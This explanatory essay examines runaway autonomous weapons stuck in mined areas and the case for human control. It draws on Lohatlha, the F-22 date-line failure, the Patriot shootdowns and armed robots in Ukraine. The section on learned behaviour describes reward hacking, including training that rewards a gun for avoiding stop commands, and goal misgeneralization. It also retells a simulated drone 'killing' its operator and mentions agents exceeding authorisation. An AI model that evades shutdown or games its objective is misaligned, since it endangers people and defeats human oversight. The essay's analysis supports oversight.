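# Runaway autonomous weapons in mined areas and the case for human control

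## The scenario and the terms needed to discuss it

A runaway weapon is a weapon that stays armed, attacks targets nobody intended, and does not stop when its operators command it to. The worry is mostly about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. A runaway weapon is harder to deal with inside a minefield. The people outside can wait until it runs out of ammunition or power, try to destroy it, or send someone through the mines to disable it by hand. Each option may get somebody killed, so the scenario looks like a strong reason to keep people in control of lethal autonomous weapons from the start. How strong a reason it is depends on how a weapon gets into that state, how much harm it can do there, and what an army gives up by preventing it.

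### One hypothetical case

The scenario involves a hypothetical robot based on the Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System (MAARS), which the defence company QinetiQ first shipped to the US military in 2008. According to published figures, MAARS is a tracked robot that weighs 167 kg and carries a machine gun with 450 rounds. Its battery lasts 3 to 12 hours, or up to a week in sleep mode. It also has four grenade tubes, which the scenario leaves out. A soldier drives MAARS by remote control from at most about a kilometre away and decides when to shoot. The hypothetical robot has the same body, but its software lets it pick targets and fire by itself.

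The gun stands in a mined area, which is ground that is dangerous because it contains mines or is suspected to contain them. It has lost its link, the radio connection to its operators, which jamming, a hill in the way or a broken part could cut. It fires at anything that moves. Two wounded soldiers lie within its range. The gun doesn't fire while they keep still, but it will if one of them crawls or waves for help.

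The robot's ammunition and battery limit its damage potential, which is the harm a failing weapon can do before someone corrects it or it runs out of ammunition or power. But a gun that fires only at movement may still hold most of its 450 rounds after several hours. Silence is also poor evidence that the danger is over, because the robot can stay dormant for a week, and from the edge of the minefield a dormant robot looks the same as one that has run out of ammunition or power.

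The wounded soldiers make the situation urgent, since without them waiting would do little harm. Such a weapon is also badly equipped to spare people like them. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, protects combatants who are out of the fight as well as civilians, but a trigger that responds to movement cannot detect that a soldier has stopped fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with IHL, finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which autonomous weapons used against people would not create a significant risk of violations. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists wounded, sick and surrendering combatants among those at risk.

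Operators can ordinarily stop a machine by sending it a command or by walking up to it and disabling it. In the hypothetical case, the link to the weapon has already failed, and the mines keep operators from reaching it. In 2003 the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. Defense One's 2015 article *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that Patriot's operators could at least get to the system and disable it before it killed anyone else. Without that access, a malfunctioning weapon could go on engaging targets until it ran out of ammunition or someone destroyed it. A software kill switch would not help, because it works only while the link is up and the machine still responds to software.

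Deep water or enemy fire could do the same, but mines are an especially clear example because they remain after the fighting stops and because suspicion alone is enough to keep people out. A rescuer who suspects mines has to cross the ground as slowly as one who knows they are there.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that “can identify, select, and engage a target” without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This definition follows the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The definition covers any system built from one or more weapons and the technology joined to them. Sari (2026) quotes a later version from the group's Chair, which keeps the same three verbs.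 The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) reports that the convention's 128 states agreed that September on the basic elements of a definition. They have since agreed only to two more years of work on an instrument, with no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Under this wording, a system still counts if a person set its target parameters, as somebody once did for the hypothetical robot. But as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, whoever operates such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when, or where.

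The definition also depends on capability. According to the United Nations transcript, hours before the group adopted its final report, the Chair said his understanding was that the words “is capable of” govern the whole characterisation and that a system's intended purpose is irrelevant. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Some autonomous weapons do not use it, and a fairly crude sensor might be enough for a machine that fires at whatever moves.

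### Three kinds of operation

Even with the definition settled, the same gun can work under quite different amounts of human control.

In semi-autonomous operation, the machine waits for a person's approval before each attack. TechSpot describes Bullfrog, a 300-pound gun turret from Allen Control Systems that finds, identifies and tracks targets, then presents them to an operator, who approves the shot. TechSpot objects that this reduces human oversight to a single decision, which the operator may have to make under pressure and based largely on what the software shows. The company replies that its software has robust protections against fully autonomous attacks on people.

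In supervised operation, the machine attacks on its own while a person watches and can halt it. Air and missile defences are the standard example, since incoming missiles may leave no time to approve each shot. By 2015, at least 30 countries had deployed defensive systems with supervised modes, such as Patriot and the naval system Aegis, according to Defense One. The dissertation chapter *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives Phalanx, a gun that many navies mount on ships, as another example. The US Navy says Phalanx performs the whole sequence by itself, from searching for a target to assessing whether it has killed it.

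In unsupervised operation, the machine attacks on its own and nobody can intervene. There is little public evidence of such operation. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry claimed that ten drones with no human oversight had killed a couple of Russian soldiers two years earlier, but the claim remains unproven.

A lost link affects each type of weapon differently. A semi-autonomous weapon receives no approval, so it should hold its fire unless the fault is in the part that checks for approval. An unsupervised weapon carries on as before because it doesn't use the link. A supervised weapon becomes an unsupervised one, with the same gun, software and targets, because its supervisor can no longer stop it. This is the most natural explanation for the robot in the minefield. Its operators may have chosen supervised operation in good faith and believed, correctly until the link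 dropped, that they could stop it.

### What a runaway weapon is not

Several other disasters would look much the same to the two wounded soldiers, and they call for different remedies.

An enemy might have hijacked the robot. Then somebody does intend the attacks, and the remedy lies in better security or in getting at the hijacker. Autonomy may make this easier. To steal a remotely piloted vehicle, Defense One notes, an adversary has to replicate its controls, whereas with an autonomous one it would be enough to alter the high-level guidance and let the machine carry on. (The line blurs if the intruder breaks the software without gaining control of it. That would produce a runaway weapon with a malicious cause.)

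Or a commander might have ordered an unlawful attack. The machine is then working and a stop command would halt it, but nobody sends one. More human control does not obviously help when a human ordered the crime. The GGE on LAWS text places the legal obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and expressly not on machines.

A weapon is a runaway when it carries out wrong attacks and its operators have no working way to call them off. A weapon that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile and kills the crew has made a terrible error, but it is not a runaway if it still responds to commands, because its operators can prevent a second error.

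The robot need not have aims of its own, because a corrupted target filter and a dead radio would account for everything it does. Arguments about whether advanced AI might develop goals and resist shutdown are serious, but the minefield case does not depend on them.

Stanisław Lem's story “The Hunt”, from *Tales of Pirx the Pilot* (1968), is a fictional forerunner of this scenario. Bereś's *A Typescript Found in a Folder* describes how a meteorite hits a mining robot on the Moon, its programming goes wrong, and it fires its laser at anything that moves while the pilot Pirx joins the hunt for it. Kirkus Reviews' *More Tales of Pirx the Pilot* called it a “berserk mining robot”. Damage is enough to explain the robot's behaviour, unlike that of the thinking machine that fights for its life in another Lem story of the same title.

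### How near practice comes to the case

The closest stationary equivalent is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed for the Korean Demilitarized Zone. Its software treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and checks for a spoken access code. If the person doesn't give a valid code within a short time, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its machine gun. An operator can override it.

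Sources disagree about whether the gun can fire without a person. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic mode, but in 2010 a company spokesman denied that the gun could fire automatically at what it detects. *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems* counts the border guns of South Korea and Israel as autonomous weapons but acknowledges that the classification depends on how one reads the specifications. A gun with a fully automatic mode would count as an autonomous weapon on the GGE Chair's reading, even if soldiers habitually approved every shot.

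Mobile armed robots have become a regular part of the war in Ukraine. According to Antena 3's *Imagini în premiere*, the first reported ground attack by robots in place of infantry took place in December 2024 near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region. A year later, Ukrainian officers said that one robot with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, quotes an officer of the Third Army Corps as saying that only the robot was at the position. It withdrew every 48 hours for maintenance and ammunition. LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* reports that a soldier could pilot it from as far as 15 miles away, that the maintenance team worked more than two miles behind the front, and that AI helped it across rough ground.

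The pace picked up during 2026. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how drone operators used two machine-gun robots and three aerial drones to kill a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillya. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives a total for August that includes supply runs and evacuations, so it is weak evidence of how many robots carry guns. In November, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots forward without soldiers, and Russian drones stopped them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

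The hardware in the hypothetical case already exists. So does the isolation, since nobody can easily reach and switch off a robot that spends two days at a time alone on a contested position. The software, however, is not yet free to fire on its own. In the 45-day mission and the attack near Dobropillya, people operated the robots remotely, and the AI that LBC mentions handled terrain. If a robot like that loses its link, its gun should stop firing. Public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack, as Anews notes. Still, the step from these robots to the one in the minefield looks fairly small, and an army that keeps losing robots to jamming has an obvious motive to let them fight on without the link.

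### The argument in six premises

None of this shows that people should keep control of lethal autonomous weapons. The robot in the minefield may well have had a human supervisor who became useless just when the soldiers needed one. An opponent could fairly say that the case counts against radio links at least as much as against autonomy. Concluding from the scenario that armed forces should keep a person able to intervene requires all of the following premises.

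1. Autonomous weapons can run away. Some realistic chain of faults leaves a weapon armed, attacking the wrong things and beyond the reach of commands.
2. Testing cannot exclude it. Testers can harden a system only against risks they know about, Defense One argues, and an enemy who spoofs, hacks and jams will keep producing new ones.
3. Built-in limits leave a remainder. Timers, boundaries and automatic shutdowns cut the harm, but some of it gets past them.
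4. Stopping a runaway weapon from outside can cost lives, whether the people outside wait, shoot at it or walk in.
5. A person able to intervene reduces the harm. That person needs enough time to notice the failure, and either a working link or a way to reach the machine.
6. The military cost of that control is worth paying. Human approval takes time that a missile defence may not have, and it depends on communications that an enemy will try to jam, so an army that insists on it will sometimes lose engagements that a less careful opponent would win.

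## How a weapon goes on attacking after its operators lose control

A weapon runs away when it attacks the wrong things and its operators' commands fail at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that a gun attacks wrongly on one mission in 1,000 and that commands fail on one mission in 100. If the two faults were independent, they would coincide on one mission in 100,000. But commands could fail much more often when the gun is already attacking wrongly. If whatever corrupts the targeting also blocks the commands half the time, the gun runs away on one mission in 2,000.

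*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists causes of failure including coding errors, jamming and poorly designed controls. It also notes that a failed system may keep working, but very differently. A runaway is most likely to result from causes that can change how the weapon behaves and stop its operators from controlling it at the same time.

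### Mechanical faults and the gun at Lohatlha

The simplest cause is a broken part. A gun may then swing or fire without a command from its software, and a stop command may have no effect because the software no longer controls the broken part. In the best-known accident of this kind, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise on 12 October 2007 at Lohatlha, a South African army training centre in the Northern Cape.

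Defence minister Lekota gave parliament the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight 35 mm guns, each with two barrels and a crew of four, stood in a row 20 metres apart and fired at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The crews had set the guns to manual mode, in which they aimed each gun and clamped its barrels in place. In electric mode, the barrels move and a computer keeps them within preset boundaries. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, pointing along the row, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second.

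Accounts of the burst disagree. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports Lekota as saying it lasted an eighth of a second, but 15 shots in that time would be 7,200 a minute from one barrel, far too fast for a cannon of this size. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives eight shells in two seconds. An early press report, IOL's *9 killed in army horror*, said the gun emptied two 250-round magazines, although Lekota said each magazine held 137 rounds. If either Lekota's or Engelbrecht's duration is right, the firing was over before anyone could have reacted. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) mentions an officer who reportedly risked her life trying to stop the gun and failed, but a burst that short would have left almost no time to try.

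In January 2008 a board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board wanted the guns redesigned and tested again before the army accepted them back.

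The board and the police also ruled out negligence and a software glitch. Richard Young, who ran a defence electronics company, was sure there had been negligence. He told Engelbrecht that his information suggested the end-stops were missing, which would have kept the gun from turning beyond its permitted arc and disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. Shortly after the accident, before the board reported, Young had told ITWeb that he could not believe the cause was purely mechanical. His company had worked on upgrades to the army's air defences in the 1990s, and he said that during firing trials he had watched a gun go out of control several times. The people running the trials strung a rope between two steel poles to restrain it, and the gun knocked the poles down.

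According to the official account, the gun did not identify or select anybody. Its crew had aimed it, a part broke, and the barrels swung towards the next gun. Even if the gun's electric mode made it an autonomous weapon by definition, automatic targeting would still have played no part in the deaths. The Register, however, wondered whether software was to blame for a “berserker”, and the headline of MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* called the gun a robot.

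Young's doubts are harder to dismiss than the headlines because outsiders cannot check the board's reasoning. A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, she told parliament that the incident was so sensitive that the chief of the defence force would brief her on the findings in person if she asked. The public did get a conference poster on how the investigation had proceeded, Kirsten (2008) in *Accident investigation*.

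Even with its cause in doubt, the Lohatlha accident is a poor comparison for the gun in the minefield. It shows that a gun can kill people on its own side without any targeting software, and faster than anyone can respond. But to keep attacking for hours, a weapon needs power, a working ammunition feed and something that repeatedly triggers it. Software is much more likely than a broken pin to keep triggering the weapon.

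### Software errors and unforeseen surroundings

A software error does not damage the hardware, so the gun still aims well and fires reliably, but the code makes it do things its programmers did not intend. Most errors are harmless. A dangerous one might freeze the part of the program that processes commands while the part that tracks and fires keeps running, so the weapon would keep firing after its operators sent the stop command.

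*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) puts the software industry's average at 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. Rigorous testing has reduced that to 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases. The F-22, a US fighter aircraft, had 1.7 million lines of code in 2007, according to Time, so even at these lower rates it would have 170 to 850 errors.

One of the F-22's errors appeared on 10 February 2007, during the aircraft's first overseas deployment. About a third of the way from Hawaii to Japan, a group of F-22s began to lose satellite navigation and communications. Time attributes this to the software having no instructions for crossing the international date line, since satellite navigation depends on precise dates and times. The pilots followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had a software patch within 48 hours.

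Retellings have somewhat exaggerated the story. Scharre describes a total computer failure on eight aircraft, but his source, the retired general Don Sheppard, told CNN that the F-22s had lost navigation, fuel systems and part of their communications, according to Defense Industry Daily. FlightGlobal reported 12 aircraft. The Air Force confirmed to FlightGlobal that there had been a problem with navigation software but would not discuss the date line.

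The F-22s' failure at the date line is a good example of an unforeseen interaction between a machine and its surroundings. Everybody involved knew where the line was, but Scharre points out that testing still missed what it would do to the software. The incident shows that one surprise can disrupt navigation and communications together, although the F-22s attacked nobody and so it isn't a case of a runaway weapon. An unmanned gun might depend on satellite navigation to determine where it may fire and on a radio to receive a stop command. If it lost both at once, it would have no pilot aboard to step in, whereas the F-22 pilots could follow a tanker home.

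### Lost links and enemy deception

Losing the link to a weapon is dangerous because its operators can no longer correct its errors. The loss does not by itself make the weapon attack the wrong target.

Armies are also buying weapons meant to keep attacking after they lose contact with their operators. An operator designates a target and software flies the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, both Russia and Ukraine now use it routinely. One Ukrainian firm sells a module for it from $150 and claims it raises hit rates two to five times. A person still chooses the target, and less can change in a few seconds. But if a civilian car pulls up beside the target in that time and the radio is jammed, nobody can call the drone off.

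An enemy can deceive a weapon even when it has no fault, either by feeding it false data, which engineers call spoofing, or by studying how it behaves and exploiting that. If a sentry gun always fires on vehicles that approach at a certain speed, the enemy can get a friendly vehicle to approach at that speed, and the gun will fire on it. Image-recognition software can also make mistakes that people would not predict. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers produced pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The software identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence.

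If an enemy deceives a gun with false data and the operators see the same data, its attacks will look correct to them, and they may never send a stop command. The enemy also has a strong reason to jam the gun's link. An accidental targeting error and an accidental radio failure might not happen together, but an enemy can cause both at once.

### Learned behaviour

Engineers train a machine-learning system, usually by adjusting it until it scores well on examples or in simulation, rather than writing every rule themselves. UNIDIR quotes AI researchers who warn that accidents can happen when designers specify the wrong objective or take too little care over the learning process.

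The first is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. For example, a gun might train in simulation and earn a point for every hit its own camera confirms. Burnt-out vehicles never move and are easy to hit, so the gun may learn to shoot at wrecks. In the field, it would then waste ammunition on them and endanger anyone sheltering behind them. Worse, because a stopped gun earns no points, training could also reward it for avoiding or delaying stop commands if the simulation includes them and gives the gun a way to do so.

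In 2023 *The Guardian*, as summarised by the Belarusian broadcaster СТВ, reported on a simulated US test in which a drone was tasked with destroying enemy air defences. When the operator ordered it not to attack, the drone “killed” the operator for getting in its way. Nobody was hurt. The account rests on remarks by one US colonel, Tucker Hamilton, and is best treated as a thought experiment. It illustrates how a badly chosen score could lead a machine to attack the person supervising it, but it is not evidence that any machine has done so.

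The second problem is goal misgeneralization, in which the score is right but the training examples fit more than one goal, and the system learns the wrong one. Suppose that every hostile figure in a sentry gun's training moves and every harmless one keeps still. A gun that has learned to fire at movement will score the same as one that has learned to fire at enemies, and further training on the same examples will not separate them. But the gun that fires at movement would also shoot a wounded soldier waving for help. This could be how the gun in the minefield came to fire at whatever moves, without any broken part or enemy interference.

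Engineers can keep the cut-off separate from the learned software, for instance with a switch that disconnects the trigger. Learned behaviour can then still cause a wrong attack, but the failure of the command to stop it must have another cause, such as a lost link. The risk is greater where the learned software also handles the commands sent to it. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) reports that some software agents went beyond what their operators had authorised in 2026, although these agents were not weapons.

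### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Public reports contain no confirmed case of a runaway AI-guided weapon killing people. The closest is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Hindustan Times, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drones had no radio link to their operators. As one drone approached, its software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three of them.

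Nobody could have recalled that drone, and it probably hit something its operators had not intended. But it destroyed itself in a single explosion, whereas a runaway stays armed and can attack again. Its operators also gave up control at launch rather than losing it through a fault. The software seems to have selected the kind of target it was trained to select, so the fatal error may have been a simple miss. The drone might still count as a runaway if the only test is whether a weapon can be recalled. But the difference matters in the minefield scenario, because a drone that has exploded does not keep rescuers away.

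The earlier attack by ten drones near Bakhmut is a weaker example of lost control. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said of such a launch that “we know everything will be dead” in the selected area. If his account is true, the drones did what their users wanted.

The lack of confirmed cases offers limited reassurance. Investigators worked out what happened in Zaporizhzhia because a small computer survived in the wreckage and its makers had not encrypted it. Had the explosion destroyed it, the strike might have looked like any other drone attack. Armies also have little reason to publicise a weapon that attacked its own side.

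Trials of unmanned boats have produced better-documented failures, although none involved shooting. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 boats that ran on software from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and personnel spent the night towing them ashore, according to Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which cites The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). The following month, an unmanned boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The Maritime Executive attributes the acceleration to a command someone sent by mistake. In July one drone boat stalled during a test off California, and another hit it at speed and vaulted over its deck.

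Jeans, reporting for Reuters, cites an anonymous person with direct knowledge who blamed the June and July incidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software meant to steer them. Such a breakdown is uncomfortably close to a stop command that arrives but has no effect. The boats in May failed more safely because they stopped, but they still became a hazard to other vessels.

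An armed machine that stops and no longer responds to its operators would be a hazard even if it never fired. Scharre, crediting John Borrie of UNIDIR, compares one to a "mad guard dog" and suggests that an army could mine an area by accident. People would have to avoid the area, much as they avoid ground they suspect is mined.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are bound to have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. In a complex system, parts that seem unrelated can affect each other in ways nobody has worked out. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to step in. Accidents in such systems may be rare, but Perrow called them normal because they follow from how the system is built.

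His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a pressure valve opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator failed too. No single fault was remarkable, and the whole sequence took 13 seconds. The operators could not have known about the faults that mattered. They needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

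Scharre thinks autonomous weapons will be prone to accidents of this kind, and he interprets the 2003 Patriot shootdowns the same way. The theory fits the F-22s quite well but not Lohatlha, at least on the board's account, because one part broke there and a routine inspection could have found the sheared pins.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations are more hopeful. Beginning in the 1980s with a group at the University of California, Berkeley, they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations that ran dangerous operations for years with few serious accidents. They attributed this largely to how people worked. Crews trained constantly and reported small errors before they grew, several people checked the same thing, and in an emergency whoever understood the problem could make the decision, whatever their rank. Scharre grants that NASA's teams got the errors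 in the space shuttle's code down to zero, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines. He thinks it would be impossible to do the same work for the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million.

This reply is reasonable, and Perrow's word "inevitable" can mislead, since an accident that is certain over a thousand years may not worry an army planning for ten. But the methods that make organisations reliable transfer badly to an unsupervised weapon. They depend on people who notice small deviations and correct them during the operation, and an unsupervised weapon has no such people. They also depend on news of failures reaching others who use the same equipment, which did not happen at Lohatlha. A weapon in war may also face an enemy who is trying to make it fail, unlike an aircraft carrier's flight deck on a peacetime exercise.

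### Why testing cannot rule it out

Even without an enemy, testers struggle to rule out rare failures. If a weapon has a chance *p* of failing on each run, the chance that it completes *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, *n* perfect runs rule out only values of *p* above roughly 3/*n*, because those values would make such a record less than 5% likely. So 3,000 perfect runs show only that the weapon probably fails less than once in 1,000 runs. Showing that it fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million perfect runs.

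The Lohatlha accident illustrates how little a clean record can mean. According to Lekota, another battery had done the same exercise two days earlier, and its eight guns had fired between 500 and 800 rounds each, at least 4,000 in total, without trouble.

Even a rare failure becomes likely once an army uses a weapon enough. If a gun has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking wrongly each time it meets somebody, the chance of at least one wrong attack in a million encounters is 63%. Scharre adds that identical weapons share their flaws. Thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time, but a software flaw may affect every copy of a gun that meets the same conditions.

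The arithmetic also overstates what testing can show, because it assumes that tests resemble war. A weapon's behaviour may depend on light, weather, terrain, battery level, software version and what other machines nearby are transmitting. Just 20 conditions that can each be present or absent produce more than a million combinations. Simulation lets testers run far more trials, but it contains only the conditions that its designers thought to include. If they had forgotten the date line, a simulator could have run any number of F-22 flights to Japan without revealing the fault that crossing it caused. An enemy looks for combinations the testers missed, so the failure rate in a fair sample of conditions is a poor guide to the rate in battle. Changing the software adds more uncertainty, because the clean test record is for the old version.

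The second premise therefore holds, but only in a modest form. Testing can make a runaway less likely, and perhaps very unlikely for a crude weapon in a simple setting, but it cannot show that the risk is zero or establish with much confidence how small it is. Testers can check a simple cut-off much more thoroughly than a targeting program. A switch that depends on four yes-or-no inputs has only 16 possible input combinations, and a tester can check them all in an afternoon. A cut-off inside the weapon is therefore an obvious safeguard to consider, provided that it still works when no signal can reach it.

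## How far a human supervisor limits the harm

Besides a cut-off inside the weapon, the obvious safeguard is a person who watches the weapon and can stop it. Testers can't check a person as thoroughly as a switch, and supervisors get tired, look away or trust the machine too much. But an unreliable supervisor may still be worth having. The fifth premise holds as long as a failing weapon does less harm when somebody can intervene than when nobody can. The size of that reduction depends on both the weapon and the supervisor.

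### What damage potential consists of

Scharre treats the hazard of the task as one part of a weapon's damage potential. That hazard depends on what the weapon carries, what it attacks and where. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser. A weapon that attacks people is a greater risk to civilians than one that attacks only tanks or radars.

The harm also depends on how long it takes to correct a failure once it starts. A person who approves each attack can refuse the next one, but a supervisor takes longer because they have to realise that something is wrong, work out what to do and get a command to the machine. A supervisor may also have less control than they appear to. Scharre compares the position to sitting in a self-driving car in dense, fast traffic without paying attention, where having a steering wheel within reach gives only "the illusion of control".

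The harm the weapon does in that time depends on how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Scharre illustrates this with weapons that home in on enemy radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit only a radar within its narrow view. Harpy, a drone that dives into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. A hypothetical larger drone might carry several missiles and stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours.

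Suppose HARM, Harpy and the large drone all use the same faulty sensor, which mistakes friendly radars for hostile ones. HARM flies for only a few minutes, so it will probably find nothing to hit besides its intended target. Harpy has far more time to find a wrong target, but it can destroy only one. The large drone can keep firing at friendly radars until it runs out of missiles. If a person had to approve each of its launches, that person could refuse after the first mistake, which would reduce the harm even with the same sensor.

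The last factor is the number of identical machines in use. Scharre argues that because these machines share the same flaws, an army should consider the damage they could do if they all failed together.

### The gun in the minefield, with numbers

The following example combines these parts, using invented numbers except for the gun's 450 rounds. Suppose the gun fires a 15-round burst every 20 seconds, so it runs out of ammunition after 30 bursts, or ten minutes. Each burst has a 10% chance of hitting one person nobody meant to hit, and people remain exposed throughout. Expected casualties are the average number of people hit if the same failure happened many times.

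| Who can stop the gun | Bursts fired | Expected casualties from one gun | From 20 guns with the same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who must approve each burst and refuses after the first bad one | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| A supervisor who halts the gun after 60 seconds | 3 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Nobody | 30 | 3 | 60 |

The table uses the formula *m* × *p* × *n*, where *m* is the number of guns, *p* is the chance that a burst hits somebody, and *n* is the number of bursts each gun fires before it stops. For a supervised gun, *n* is the supervisor's delay divided by the time between bursts, with a maximum of 30, the number of bursts in the magazine.

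Doubling the 10% figure would double every number in the table, but the unsupervised gun would still do ten times as much harm as the supervised one. That ratio depends on how quickly the supervisor acts compared with how quickly the gun fires. If the gun fired every two seconds, it would empty its magazine within the minute that the supervisor needs to stop it, and supervision would save nobody. (The burst at Lohatlha ended before anyone could have reacted.) If it fired every five minutes, the supervisor would stop it after one burst and limit the harm as well as a person who approves each burst. A gun that fires only at movement might well be this slow.

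The result also depends heavily on the assumption that people remain exposed. If everybody found cover after two minutes, the unsupervised gun would cause 0.6 expected casualties rather than 3, only twice as many as the supervised one. If only the two wounded soldiers were in range, it could hit at most two people, and with the same 10% chance per burst until it had hit both, it would hit about 1.8 on average.

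The estimate of 0.1 expected casualties with a person who approves each burst is the most sensitive to its assumptions. It assumes that this person approves one bad burst, sees that the gun aimed at the wrong thing and refuses the next. But nine in ten bad bursts hit nobody, so if the person realises the mistake only when somebody falls, the expected casualties rise to about 0.96, more than with the supervisor who needs a minute. Requiring approval for each burst therefore helps much less if the person approving it cannot tell a bad burst from a good one.

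The figure of 60 for 20 guns assumes that they all meet the conditions that trigger the flaw, and that nobody stops any of them. If the guns failed on different days, the army might switch off the other 19 after the first failure. A shared flaw is most dangerous when something triggers it in all the guns at once, such as an attack by an enemy who has found it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The example also assumes that the supervisor notices the failure and acts. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had the authority and the equipment to prevent a wrong attack, but twice shot down friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

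*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an unusually close account of the Patriot missile system by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. Hawley first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of what had gone wrong with it. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

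In late March, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have threatened the battery. The system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves to friendly radars should have exposed the mistake, but it failed too. Scharre quotes the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, as saying that this system had performed poorly in many training exercises. The crew saw what appeared to be an incoming missile and had no sign that it was a friendly aircraft.

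Accounts differ on what the crew did next. Scharre says the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and an operator approved the shot. Hawley suggests it was in automatic mode, in which case the crew failed to veto it. If Scharre is right, the case is more awkward for advocates of human control, because a person approved the first wrong attack under the strictest of the three kinds of operation.

Commanders then had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before Patriot fired. The next shootdown, on 2 April, happened with this safeguard in place. Patriot displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order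 allowed them to fire, and the first available launcher did. The interceptor switched on its seeker and found no ballistic missile. Hawley thinks it then locked on to a nearby US Navy F-18.

The crews had very little time. Hawley explains that a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to take part in each step of an engagement, and often too fast for a crew to get permission from the Air Force. In 2004 Michael Vane, the general responsible for the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The minute is a figure of speech, but crews do have almost nothing to do until they suddenly have to understand the whole situation.

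An Army board concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight. He thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts that those who fired knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18.

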